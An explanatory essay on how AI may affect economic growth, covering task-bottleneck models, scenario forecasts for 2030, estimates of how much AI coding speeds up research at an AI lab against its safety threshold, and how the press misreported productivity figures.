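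If some tasks always need people, output eventually grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. They expect that for at least several decades people will still do some kinds of work, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building.

They also calculate the effect of AI doing all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, GDP would rise by about 19% (they give 18%). This surprisingly small gain depends on the assumption that the amount of all other work stays the same, so the people who used to do the cognitive work contribute nothing afterwards.

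The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in 2026 that bottleneck tasks become more valuable and that workers refocus on them. The table applies that idea to the same example. Its assumptions are that cognitive workers, other workers and capital each initially earn a third of GDP, and that an office worker who changes jobs is as productive as the people already doing the new job.

| After AI takes over cognitive work | GDP gain at σ = 0.3 | GDP gain at σ = 0.5 |
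|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 19% | 50% |
| Capital grows until it earns its old return | 35% | 100% |
| Cognitive workers move to the remaining work | 48% | 100% |
| Both | 169% | 300% |

At σ = 0.3, the gain rises from 19% to 169% once workers move and firms invest. Moving is easy for an analyst who spends her memo hours with clients instead, but much harder for an accountant who has to become an electrician, so the 169% would take many years and some of it might never come. But a forecast of 19% assumes that labour worth a third of GDP sits idle. The full model in Jones and Tonetti's simulations lets workers move and capital grow.

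### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed set of tasks, all of them necessary. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Firms invest 20% of output, and 5% of the capital stock wears out each year. To fit the model to history, Jones and Tonetti needed to know the share of tasks machines did in each decade. No such statistics exist, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By its estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year.

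Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and the result is sensitive to it. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines could be improving as little as 0.1 points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6.

The feedback between research and output determines whether growth explodes. In the January draft, 1% more research eventually yields about a third of a percent more ideas, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Those ideas raise output by about 1.4%, mainly through better machines and the investment that follows. Research gets a fixed share of output, so it also grows by 1.4%, and the next round is bigger than the last. If Φ is the percentage by which output rises for each 1% of extra research, growth accelerates without limit when

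Φ > 1

A Φ of 1.4 is well above the threshold, but the explosion is slow. In a simplified one-equation version of the model, the time until output becomes infinite is 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate). With initial growth of 1.4% a year, that is 1/(0.4 × 0.014), or nearly 180 years.

In the January simulations, output per person is only 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. Jones and Tonetti ran one version in which machines eventually do every task, one in which 3% of tasks always need people, and one in between. The three paths are almost indistinguishable for 75 years. A single 25% rise in research productivity lifts the gain after 20 years from 4% to 22%, so it matters far more over that period than whether the last 3% of tasks can ever be automated.

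Two months later they lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3 and replaced these results. The March draft simulates one future in which AI continues the historical trend of US business as a whole, and another in which the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, where the tasks left to people have shrunk by about 4.2% a year. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in the summer, describes a still later version in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

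| Version | σ | Assumption about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.5 | Continues past automation | Output 4% above trend in 2040 |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | Continues past automation | Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| March 2026 | 0.3 | Whole economy resembles the computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Later in 2026 | 0.2 | "Moore's Law Everywhere" | Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 |

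The fastest path became much faster between January and the summer because Jones and Tonetti added scenarios with quicker automation, even though a lower σ should make bottlenecks worse. Anyone who quotes "4% by 2040" as their finding is relying on a superseded draft and leaving out the fast scenarios.

### How fast would automation have to be?

Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, similarly concludes that the more tasks depend on one another, the more of the growth comes at the end, when machines take over the last tasks. But the review considers bottlenecks unlikely to prevent explosive growth if full automation is possible, and finds slow adoption a more compelling objection.

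Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) find that growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. A rule that follows from Jones and Tonetti's equations gives an idea of the speeds involved. As long as labour's share of income holds steady,

growth in output per person ≈ automation rate ÷ (1 − σ) + people's own improvement and other sources

The automation rate is the percentage of the tasks still left to people that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.3, the historical rate of 1.7% contributes 2.4 percentage points to annual growth, and the other sources subtract 0.1, for total growth of 2.3%. Growth of 10% a year would require an automation rate of about 7%, four times the historical rate. The number of tasks left to people would then halve every ten years. Growth of 30% would require a rate of about 21%. If σ is 0.5, the required rates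 are roughly 5.5% for 10% growth and 15% for 30% growth.

A constant automation rate gives constant growth, even when bottlenecks are widespread. For growth to keep accelerating, the automation rate has to keep rising, or machines have to take over every task. The supply of machines also has to keep up with automation. If the number of tasks AI can do grows faster than firms can build computers, robots and power stations, capital becomes the scarce input, so labour's share of income falls and growth is lower than the automation rate implies.

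Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% annual growth by 2040, reasoning that σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering once the weak links no longer require human labour, and that general-purpose robots will reach that point around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor also objects that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show how general-purpose AI affects the automation rate. That is a fair criticism of any forecast based on the historical 1.7%, but it doesn't establish the new rate. The blog's evidence also comes mostly from cognitive benchmarks, which are weak evidence of how soon robots can rewire houses at a reasonable cost.

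Even then, there would be new weak links. Bayesian Investor mentions energy as one. The author also accepts that people might still do some jobs, perhaps dementia care or professional sport, but argues that a rapidly expanding industrial economy would not need those jobs.

GDP still counts the services that people provide, in proportion to what is spent on them. In an invented example, 60% of spending goes to these services, which grow by 1% a year, and 40% goes to automated goods, which grow by 30%. Total growth is then 0.6 + 12, or 12.6%. If automated goods become so cheap that they take up only 10% of spending, total growth falls to 0.9 + 3, or 3.9%, even though the factories are expanding as fast as before. So once machines can do everything that industry needs, slow tasks no longer hold back industrial production, but they still hold back GDP growth unless people keep spending a large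 share of their income on what machines make.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, who include Charles Jones, avoid the question of the distant future by stopping at 2030. Their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios put different values into the formula that gave a TFP gain of about 0.3% for mid-2026. With labour's share still at 0.6, the extreme scenario gives

0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 14.4%

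| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per instance, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Equivalent speedup | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Approximate rise in TFP | 0.72% | 3.24% | 14.4% |
| Rise in GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
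| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario, and extra capital accounts for the difference. By 2030 the capital stock is 2.3%, 13.8% or 56.3% larger than it would have been without AI, depending on the scenario. Multiplying that increase by capital's average share of income over the period gives a rough breakdown of the rise in GDP. The figures in the breakdown are logarithms multiplied by 100, which are close to percentages when small.

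| Source of the rise in GDP | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.7 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| More capital | 0.9 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
| Fewer people in work | −0.1 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Published rise in GDP | 1.6 | 8.0 | 28.1 |

In the extreme scenario, the rows sum to within about one point of the published rise. They match more closely in the other scenarios, where averaging capital's share is more accurate.

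Dividing the TFP gain by labour's share accounts for firms investing more when technology improves, but it would give only about 5% for the substantial scenario. The rest comes from AI replacing workers outright. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who earns $100 a day with AI that runs on $99 worth of rented computers. The saving, and so the TFP gain, is $1. But if the worker finds another job that pays $100, the old task still gets done and GDP rises by $100, of which $99 goes to the owners of the computers.

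In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of all human task instances, three-quarters of them without a worker. One new human task appears for every four that AI takes over. On net, about 6.8% of human work moves to machines, and this shift adds more to output than the cost savings do. The shift would add about as much even if AI were barely cheaper than the workers, so a forecast based only on the speedups would miss it. But someone has to pay for the computers, so this kind of rise in GDP overstates how much better off people are.

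The gain also depends on whether firms can get the computers. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns. They chose this fairly high figure because they expect much of the new capital to be computing equipment, which firms can finance worldwide and install in a year or two. If the capital stock grows by only 1% instead, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 21% rather than 32%, and the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI. If capital is available without limit at its old return, GDP rises by 43%.

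In the scenarios, only people do physical work, so it becomes the bottleneck and gains in value, as Gans and Goldfarb's argument implies. In the extreme scenario, pay outside the cognitive occupations is 34% higher than without AI, while cognitive workers earn 11.5% less. Refocusing on physical work means changing occupation, which people do slowly, so unemployment reaches 11.9%.

Even in the extreme scenario, extra research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, because that research takes decades to have its full effect. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, because new ideas in their model make workers more productive but do not help AI take over more tasks. The acceleration that Davidson and his co-authors describe therefore cannot happen in the model.

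### 5% or 15%?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. Yet they describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and accept that a standard textbook growth model can produce explosive growth from innocuous-looking numbers.

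They suggest asking how rich the country will be in 15 years and working backwards. An economy must grow by 4.7% a year to double in that time. To grow tenfold, it must grow by 16.6% a year, which would make it a hundred times as large after 30 years. This check is useful for catching careless forecasts, but it can't show that a tenfold rise is impossible. People's sense of what is plausible comes from a century of growth at about 2%.

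Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires several things to be true at once:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and no scarce physical input or unautomated service gets in the way.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and technology improves explosively.

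A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is, because the items are related. If AI automates research, for example, it will probably also spread faster through the rest of the economy. A single year of very fast growth also doesn't require every item to hold. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15.4% growth with almost no contribution from research.

Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would narrowly lose in the extreme scenario. The substantial scenario is close to their baseline, with GDP growing by a little over 4% a year on average from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. The 5.4% growth in its final year does not show how fast GDP would grow in the 2030s, because growth is high while firms are adopting AI and would fall once they had finished, unless AI kept improving or spread to physical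 work.

### Is the disagreement about σ or about speed?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the split largely to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth. That explains why the two camps reason differently, but σ accounts for little of the difference between their numbers.

All three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios use σ = 0.5. Raising σ from 0 to 1 in their TFP formula, with the small effect of new ideas left out, increases the extreme scenario's gain from 11% to 15.5%. Replacing the modest scenario's assumptions about reach, adoption and cost with the extreme ones multiplies the gain by about 20. Similarly, the two futures in Jones and Tonetti's March draft differ in which industry's history they extend, and Bayesian Investor disagrees with them about when robots will be able to do physical work.

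σ matters more in cases like infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, where raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts the gain from 19% to 50% if nothing else changes. Moll and Imas's condition about spending is partly a claim about σ too, since a low σ means that people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever gets cheap. Their other conditions concern adoption, investment, security and research. Energy, chips and other scarce inputs are a separate constraint, and could hold growth back even if machines could do every human task.

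Researchers cannot yet tell from national statistics how quickly AI will affect growth. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios all start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. The scenarios should differ sooner in three things that researchers can measure directly than they do in GDP: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of instances in which people use it, and the saving each time.

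## If AI lab staff write eight times as much code, how much faster is their research?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per person per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024. That does not make their research eight times as fast, because researchers also choose experiments, interpret results and wait for computers. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Research also depends on computing power, so the company's overall progress would speed up by less, perhaps 1.7 times.

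Whether the true speedup in overall progress is above or below 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two ways to cross it. A model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress as the sign of the second. The worry is that very fast progress in AI, weapons or other key fields could threaten international security before anyone has time to respond.

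### What the eightfold figure counts

Code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic staff merged. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for OpenAI's models in April.

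Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. But some of the extra code is useful. In April, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same.

### From code to research

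Kwa's note gives his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, which is roughly the median of the figures people told him were reasonable. He also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other half of their work.

In the simplest case, σ between code and other work is 1, so researchers still spend half their time on code. They produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else. If M is the multiple by which code output has risen and s is the share of time that code took before AI, then

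researcher output with AI ÷ researcher output without AI = M^s

With M = 8 and s = 50%, this is √8, or 2.83.

The analyst's gain from faster memos depended heavily on σ. Kwa's result hardly depends on it, because he starts from how much code people produce rather than how fast they produce it. The table applies the CES formula to both kinds of data. The second column assumes that AI makes coding eight times as fast, while the other columns assume that staff write eight times as much code, as Anthropic reports.

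| σ | Researcher output if coding is 8 times as fast | Researcher output if there is 8 times as much code | Implied speedup on code | Implied share of time on code now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.56 | 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.75 | 23 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.83 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 5.7 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the estimate based on speed doubles, while the estimate based on output rises by only 6%.

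Suppose code and other research work are substitutes, with σ = 2. Researchers then raise the share of their time spent coding from 50% to 83%, so AI has to make them only 4.8 times as fast at coding for code output to rise eightfold (4.8 × 0.83/0.5 is about 8). If the two are complements, with σ = 0.5, researchers cut their coding time to 17%, and AI has to make them 23 times as fast at coding to get the same eightfold rise. Each extra piece of code is worth less in this case, but AI frees far more time for other work, so research speeds up by about the same amount in both cases.

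They cancel this closely partly by luck. Kwa shows that a small change in σ has no effect when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. At 20 times the old code output, the same model gives a researcher output of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2. Kwa's fitted trend had already passed 10 times by the end of June, so they may not keep cancelling this closely.

The share of time spent on code before AI matters much more than σ. If researchers spent a third of their time on code instead of half, the research speedup at σ = 1 would fall from 2.83 to exactly 2. At 70% it would rise to 4.3, and at 38%, Claude's estimate for programmers in general, it would be 2.2. Kwa acknowledges the uncertainty but holds the share at 50% throughout.

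### Why the mix of work cannot be fixed

At σ = 0, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. Coding used to take half their time, so even if AI wrote code instantly, they could at most double the other work. They could then use only twice as much code, not eight times as much. So either σ is above 0 or at least three-quarters of the code they now write adds nothing to research.

Kwa thinks it is reasonable to believe that AI makes coding less than 23 times as fast and that staff still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which together imply that σ is at least 0.5. Anthropic could check this by recording how its researchers spend their time. If they still spend about half of it coding, σ is close to 1.

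This argument assumes that researchers spend their time in whatever way most advances research. A sceptic can reject that assumption and argue that, if there are good reasons to think code and other research work are strong complements, eight times as much code is a sign that people are writing too much of it.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up some coding more than other coding. A researcher can let Claude write a plotting script with little supervision, but has to check code carefully if a mistake could ruin a large experiment. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes. He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if low-stakes code is written 8 times as fast, high-stakes code is written twice as fast. He also assumes that the two kinds are complements, with σ = 0.5.

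| Share of coding time on low-stakes code before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

In the 50% row, researchers write about 12 times as much low-stakes code but only four times as much high-stakes code. They write eight times as many lines in total, but the value of the code is 6.2 times as high, and √6.2 is 2.49.

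The result now depends somewhat more on σ, which measures how easily one kind of code can replace the other. Varying σ from 0.5 to 2 changes researcher output by up to 11% in the 90% row and 17% in the 30% row. Even the lowest output figure is slightly above 2.

### Is it eight times as much useful code?

In the simple case with σ = 1, researcher output has less than doubled only if useful code has risen less than fourfold. With staff merging eight times as much code, more than half of it would have to be padding or worthless. Several factors together could make that much of the code useless.

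AI-written code may take more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. From this, Kwa makes a central estimate of 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 to correct for the extra lines gives about 4.4 times as much code, and the model with two kinds of code then gives a speedup of 1.84 to 2.08 times.

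The timing of the increase suggests that wordiness explains only part of it. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than their predecessors, so most of the later growth should be real. Even if all of the first 2.5-fold rise came from wordiness, code output would still have risen 3.2-fold, and researcher output by a factor of √3.2, or about 1.8. One could measure wordiness directly by having AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and comparing what is left.

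Cadillac tasks, where the code does something new that is hardly worth doing, are a separate problem from wordiness. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching long agent runs and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The CES formula already allows for extra code being worth less, so it is wrong only if people write more low-value code than it predicts. The value of such code also has a minimum. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at a task and they choose to do it, the code must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of the ordinary code they could have written by hand in the time the task would have taken without AI.

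That floor fails if people write code because they enjoy it. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and researchers enjoy it so much that they raise their coding time from 50% to 80%. They write eight times as much code (5 × 0.8/0.5) but do only 40% as much of everything else. At σ = 1, their output is √(8 × 0.4), or 1.8 times what it was. If they had kept coding at 50% of their time, it would have been √5, or 2.2 times. An outsider who sees only the code would estimate √8, or 2.8 times. Kwa suspects that this distortion grows as AI gets faster.

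Changes in who contributes code could also distort the eightfold figure. Anthropic divides total code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. If sales staff have started to make occasional changes, they pull the average down, and the true gain for engineers is larger than eightfold. If occasional contributors have stopped, the average rises even if nobody writes code faster, though Kwa finds this unlikely.

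An average also doesn't show how unevenly the gain is spread. If nine people in a team of ten write twice as much code and the tenth writes 62 times as much, average output rises eightfold. Taking the square root of each person's increase gives 1.4 for nine of them and 7.9 for the tenth, an average of 2.1 instead of 2.8. The example is extreme, though speedups among METR's staff also varied widely.

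Kwa thinks researcher output has at least doubled unless wordiness, low-value code or poor use of time has a very large effect. Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree, thinks moderate effects would be enough to bring the gain below that. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful code has risen about 2.7-fold and researcher output 1.6-fold. Rush considers a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single metric. That criticism seems right, given how little anyone outside Anthropic knows about the code. The eightfold increase is a good reason to think that researchers have gained a lot, but a poor basis for deciding whether their output has risen 1.6-fold or 2.8-fold.

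The estimate could also be higher. If AI also makes the rest of research 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. To test whether Claude could help with research judgement, Anthropic compared its proposed next steps with those of researchers. At 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better step 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude models did better only about 20% of the time. Such a model can catch some mistakes but can't yet replace the researcher's judgement. Code review has also become a bottleneck because Anthropic's staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

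### Researchers also need computers

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and faster researchers do not make the computers any faster. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

research progress ∝ (researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same computers, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make progress 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). To double the pace, they would have to be 3.5 times as productive.

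This is the Cobb-Douglas case again, with researchers and computers in place of tasks. If the two are stronger complements than it assumes, researchers soon run out of computers to test their ideas on. The last column of the table keeps the same weights but lowers σ between researchers and computers to 0.5.

| Researcher output | Pace of progress at σ = 1 | Pace of progress at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
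| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

If σ between researchers and computers is 0.5, researchers would have to be 11 times as productive to double the pace of progress, and even infinitely productive researchers could not raise it beyond 2.2 times. The value of this σ could therefore determine whether AI can double the pace at all with the computers a lab already has, whereas σ between code and other work hardly affects the estimate.

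Labs' computing power is also growing, by Kwa's estimate threefold a year, which multiplies the pace of research by 3^0.45, or 1.6, each year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress would be 5.1 times as fast, but AI's contribution would only just have reached a doubling. Kwa finds this alarming because a threshold that counts only AI's contribution could be crossed very late. However, some of the growth in computing power only maintains the old pace, because labs were already adding computers before AI helped with research, and new ideas tend to get harder to find.

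### Fourfold output, less than double the progress

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. A month later, the model's system card described the speedup in the company's progress as "well short of" a doubling.

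Limited computing power explains some of the gap between these statements, but not all of it. At σ = 1, a fourfold rise in researcher output would still more than double the speed of progress, to 2.1 times. Either computing power limits research more than Greenblatt's exponents suggest, or staff overestimated their gains.

The second explanation is very likely part of the answer. The question was roughly about uplift on old tasks, where the fixed-mix formula applies. If half of that work was coding, even instant code would only double output, and the other half would have to take half as long for output to quadruple. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold, and METR suspects that the answers were too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests surveying employees who understand exactly how the definitions of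 uplift differ, even if they are not a representative sample. That could reduce confusion about the question, although people who understand a definition can still misjudge their own speed.

### Just under two, or about two?

Anthropic's public position has moved closer to the threshold over the year. In February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speedup from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. In August, the company acknowledged a large speedup from AI in its public risk report, but put it at less than double. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before. Its models had reached the top of its most concrete tests, and it saw early signs of acceleration.

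The private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

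In September, Anthropic again concluded that AI had not caused a sustained doubling. Its system card relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, and later models stayed about as far above it. Anthropic takes this to mean that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. It concedes that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting very recent acceleration.

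METR came to a different view after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

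These rates measure improvement on tasks with clear answers, where AI tends to do best. The jump with Mythos Preview also came during the year METR measured. One large jump would raise that year's average rate even if progress were no faster before or after it. Another year of scores would help show whether Anthropic or METR has read the trend correctly.

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, combined with Greenblatt's exponents, gives almost the same figure. The agreement is encouraging because one calculation starts from lines of code and the other from benchmark scores, but both are uncertain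 enough that it could easily be chance.

Whether to compare 1.7 or 1.9 with the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, takes it to require that overall progress has doubled and that AI is plausibly the reason. On that reading, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If the policy instead requires AI to double the pace by itself, METR's central figures fall short. The policy also compares today's pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI may already have helped a little during the period METR used as its baseline.

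Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not cross it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), accepts the company's decision on biological weapons but disputes this one, citing METR's estimate. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own research.

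## How do labs, the press and policymakers use these numbers?

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth. Growth had averaged 1.8% a year since 2019, so this would bring it to about 3.6%. The news site PYMNTS reported that AI could speed up growth "to 1.8% annually", which would mean no change from that average. Further down, the same article correctly said that AI could raise productivity "by 1.8% a year".

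### From the paper to the news

Anthropic's wording made the mistake easy. The company wrote in its summary that AI could increase growth by 1.8% annually, "roughly twice the run rate in recent years", and a reader could take 1.8% for the doubled rate. "By 1.8%" could also mean a relative increase, which would raise a growth rate of 1.8% to only 1.83%. In the January update, Appel and colleagues wrote "1.8 percentage points", which avoids both problems.

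TIME, which saw the research before its release, kept the word "by" and told readers to take the numbers "with a large pinch of salt". TIME and PYMNTS each confused labour productivity with total factor productivity (TFP) at one point. PYMNTS gave 2.1% as average TFP growth since 1947, but that is the figure for labour productivity. TIME quoted the TFP estimate of 1.1% and wrote that "that number" was close to AI's contribution to economic growth, but the quotation from Anthropic's Peter McCrory that follows is about labour productivity, for which the estimate is 1.8%.

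The table shows which caveats appear in Anthropic's summary and in the two articles.

| Caveat | Anthropic's summary | TIME | PYMNTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure is not a prediction | Yes | No | Yes |
| It ignores how slowly people may adopt AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It assumes that AI stops improving | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It leaves out checking done outside the chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude estimated the time savings | Yes | Yes | No |
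| Tasks that AI does not speed up may become bottlenecks | Yes | No | No |
| People bring Claude the work it does well | No | No | No |

The last caveat is in the paper's list of limitations, but Anthropic left it out of the summary and neither outlet mentioned it. It could matter more than the others. In the example of the secretary's ten documents, accounting for it cut the forecast from 1.8 points to about 0.4. PYMNTS also wrote that Anthropic "measured" how long tasks take, but Claude had estimated the times both with and without AI. TIME added that the calculation assumes workers spend all the time they save on more work, a caveat that is not on Anthropic's list.

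### How a range became a halving

Two months later, Appel and colleagues adjusted the forecast for Claude's failures. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, exaggerates the change. The adjustment lowered the forecast by a third, to 1.2 points, based on data from Claude's chat website, and by 44%, to 1.0 points, based on data from companies' own software. The cut exceeds half only if tasks are also hard to substitute for one another, which lowers the forecast to between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

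The article itself gives all these figures in the right units and mentions that Anthropic expects later models to fail less often. But it omits the forecast of 2.2 to 2.6 points for tasks that can easily replace one another. The Decoder's readers therefore saw adjusted forecasts of 0.6 to 1.2 points, while Appel and colleagues' forecasts range from 0.6 to 2.6. Appel and colleagues are partly to blame, because they repeat in their conclusion that failures and bottlenecks would lower the forecast, but not that substitution would raise it.

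When The Decoder covered Anthropic's March report, it wrote that the company had earlier revised its forecasts "significantly downward". But Appel and colleagues had reproduced the 1.8-point estimate and shown how other assumptions would change it, without choosing one result as the new forecast.

### One company, many growth rates

People at Anthropic have also talked about far higher growth. Besides Amodei's 10% to 15% a year, Moll and Imas quote a post, endorsed by Elon Musk, in which the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100% a year. But in the words they quote, Douglas doesn't say how long a doubling takes, and two doublings in a decade would need growth of just under 15% a year.

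These claims can be consistent with the 1.8 points because they assume different levels of AI capability. Anthropic's forecast assumes AI stays at its 2025 level for ten years. Growth above 10% appears only in the most extreme of its economists' three scenarios for 2030, in which AI outperforms people at nearly all knowledge work. The scenarios have no probabilities, so they don't show how likely Anthropic thinks such growth is.

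*Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, describes the extreme scenario as 15% annual growth, fast enough for the economy to double in about four and a half years. But growth reaches 15% only in the final year of the model, which stops at 2030, and the economy would have to keep growing at that rate for almost five years to double. Nolan does include a more important caveat, that the model counts what the economy can produce and ignores whether anyone can afford to buy it. She also cites Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, who expects AI to improve very fast but to spread "more slowly" than most people assume.

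*Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate rather than choosing between high and low forecasts. In a single sentence, it cites Acemoglu's paper for modest growth and a paper by Korinek and Suh for a future in which output doubles but wages collapse. At about 5% unemployment, for example, it would give people investment accounts and fund training. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and support rules that slow the pace at which firms replace workers. Unemployment in the extreme scenario reaches 11.9%, above the 10% level.

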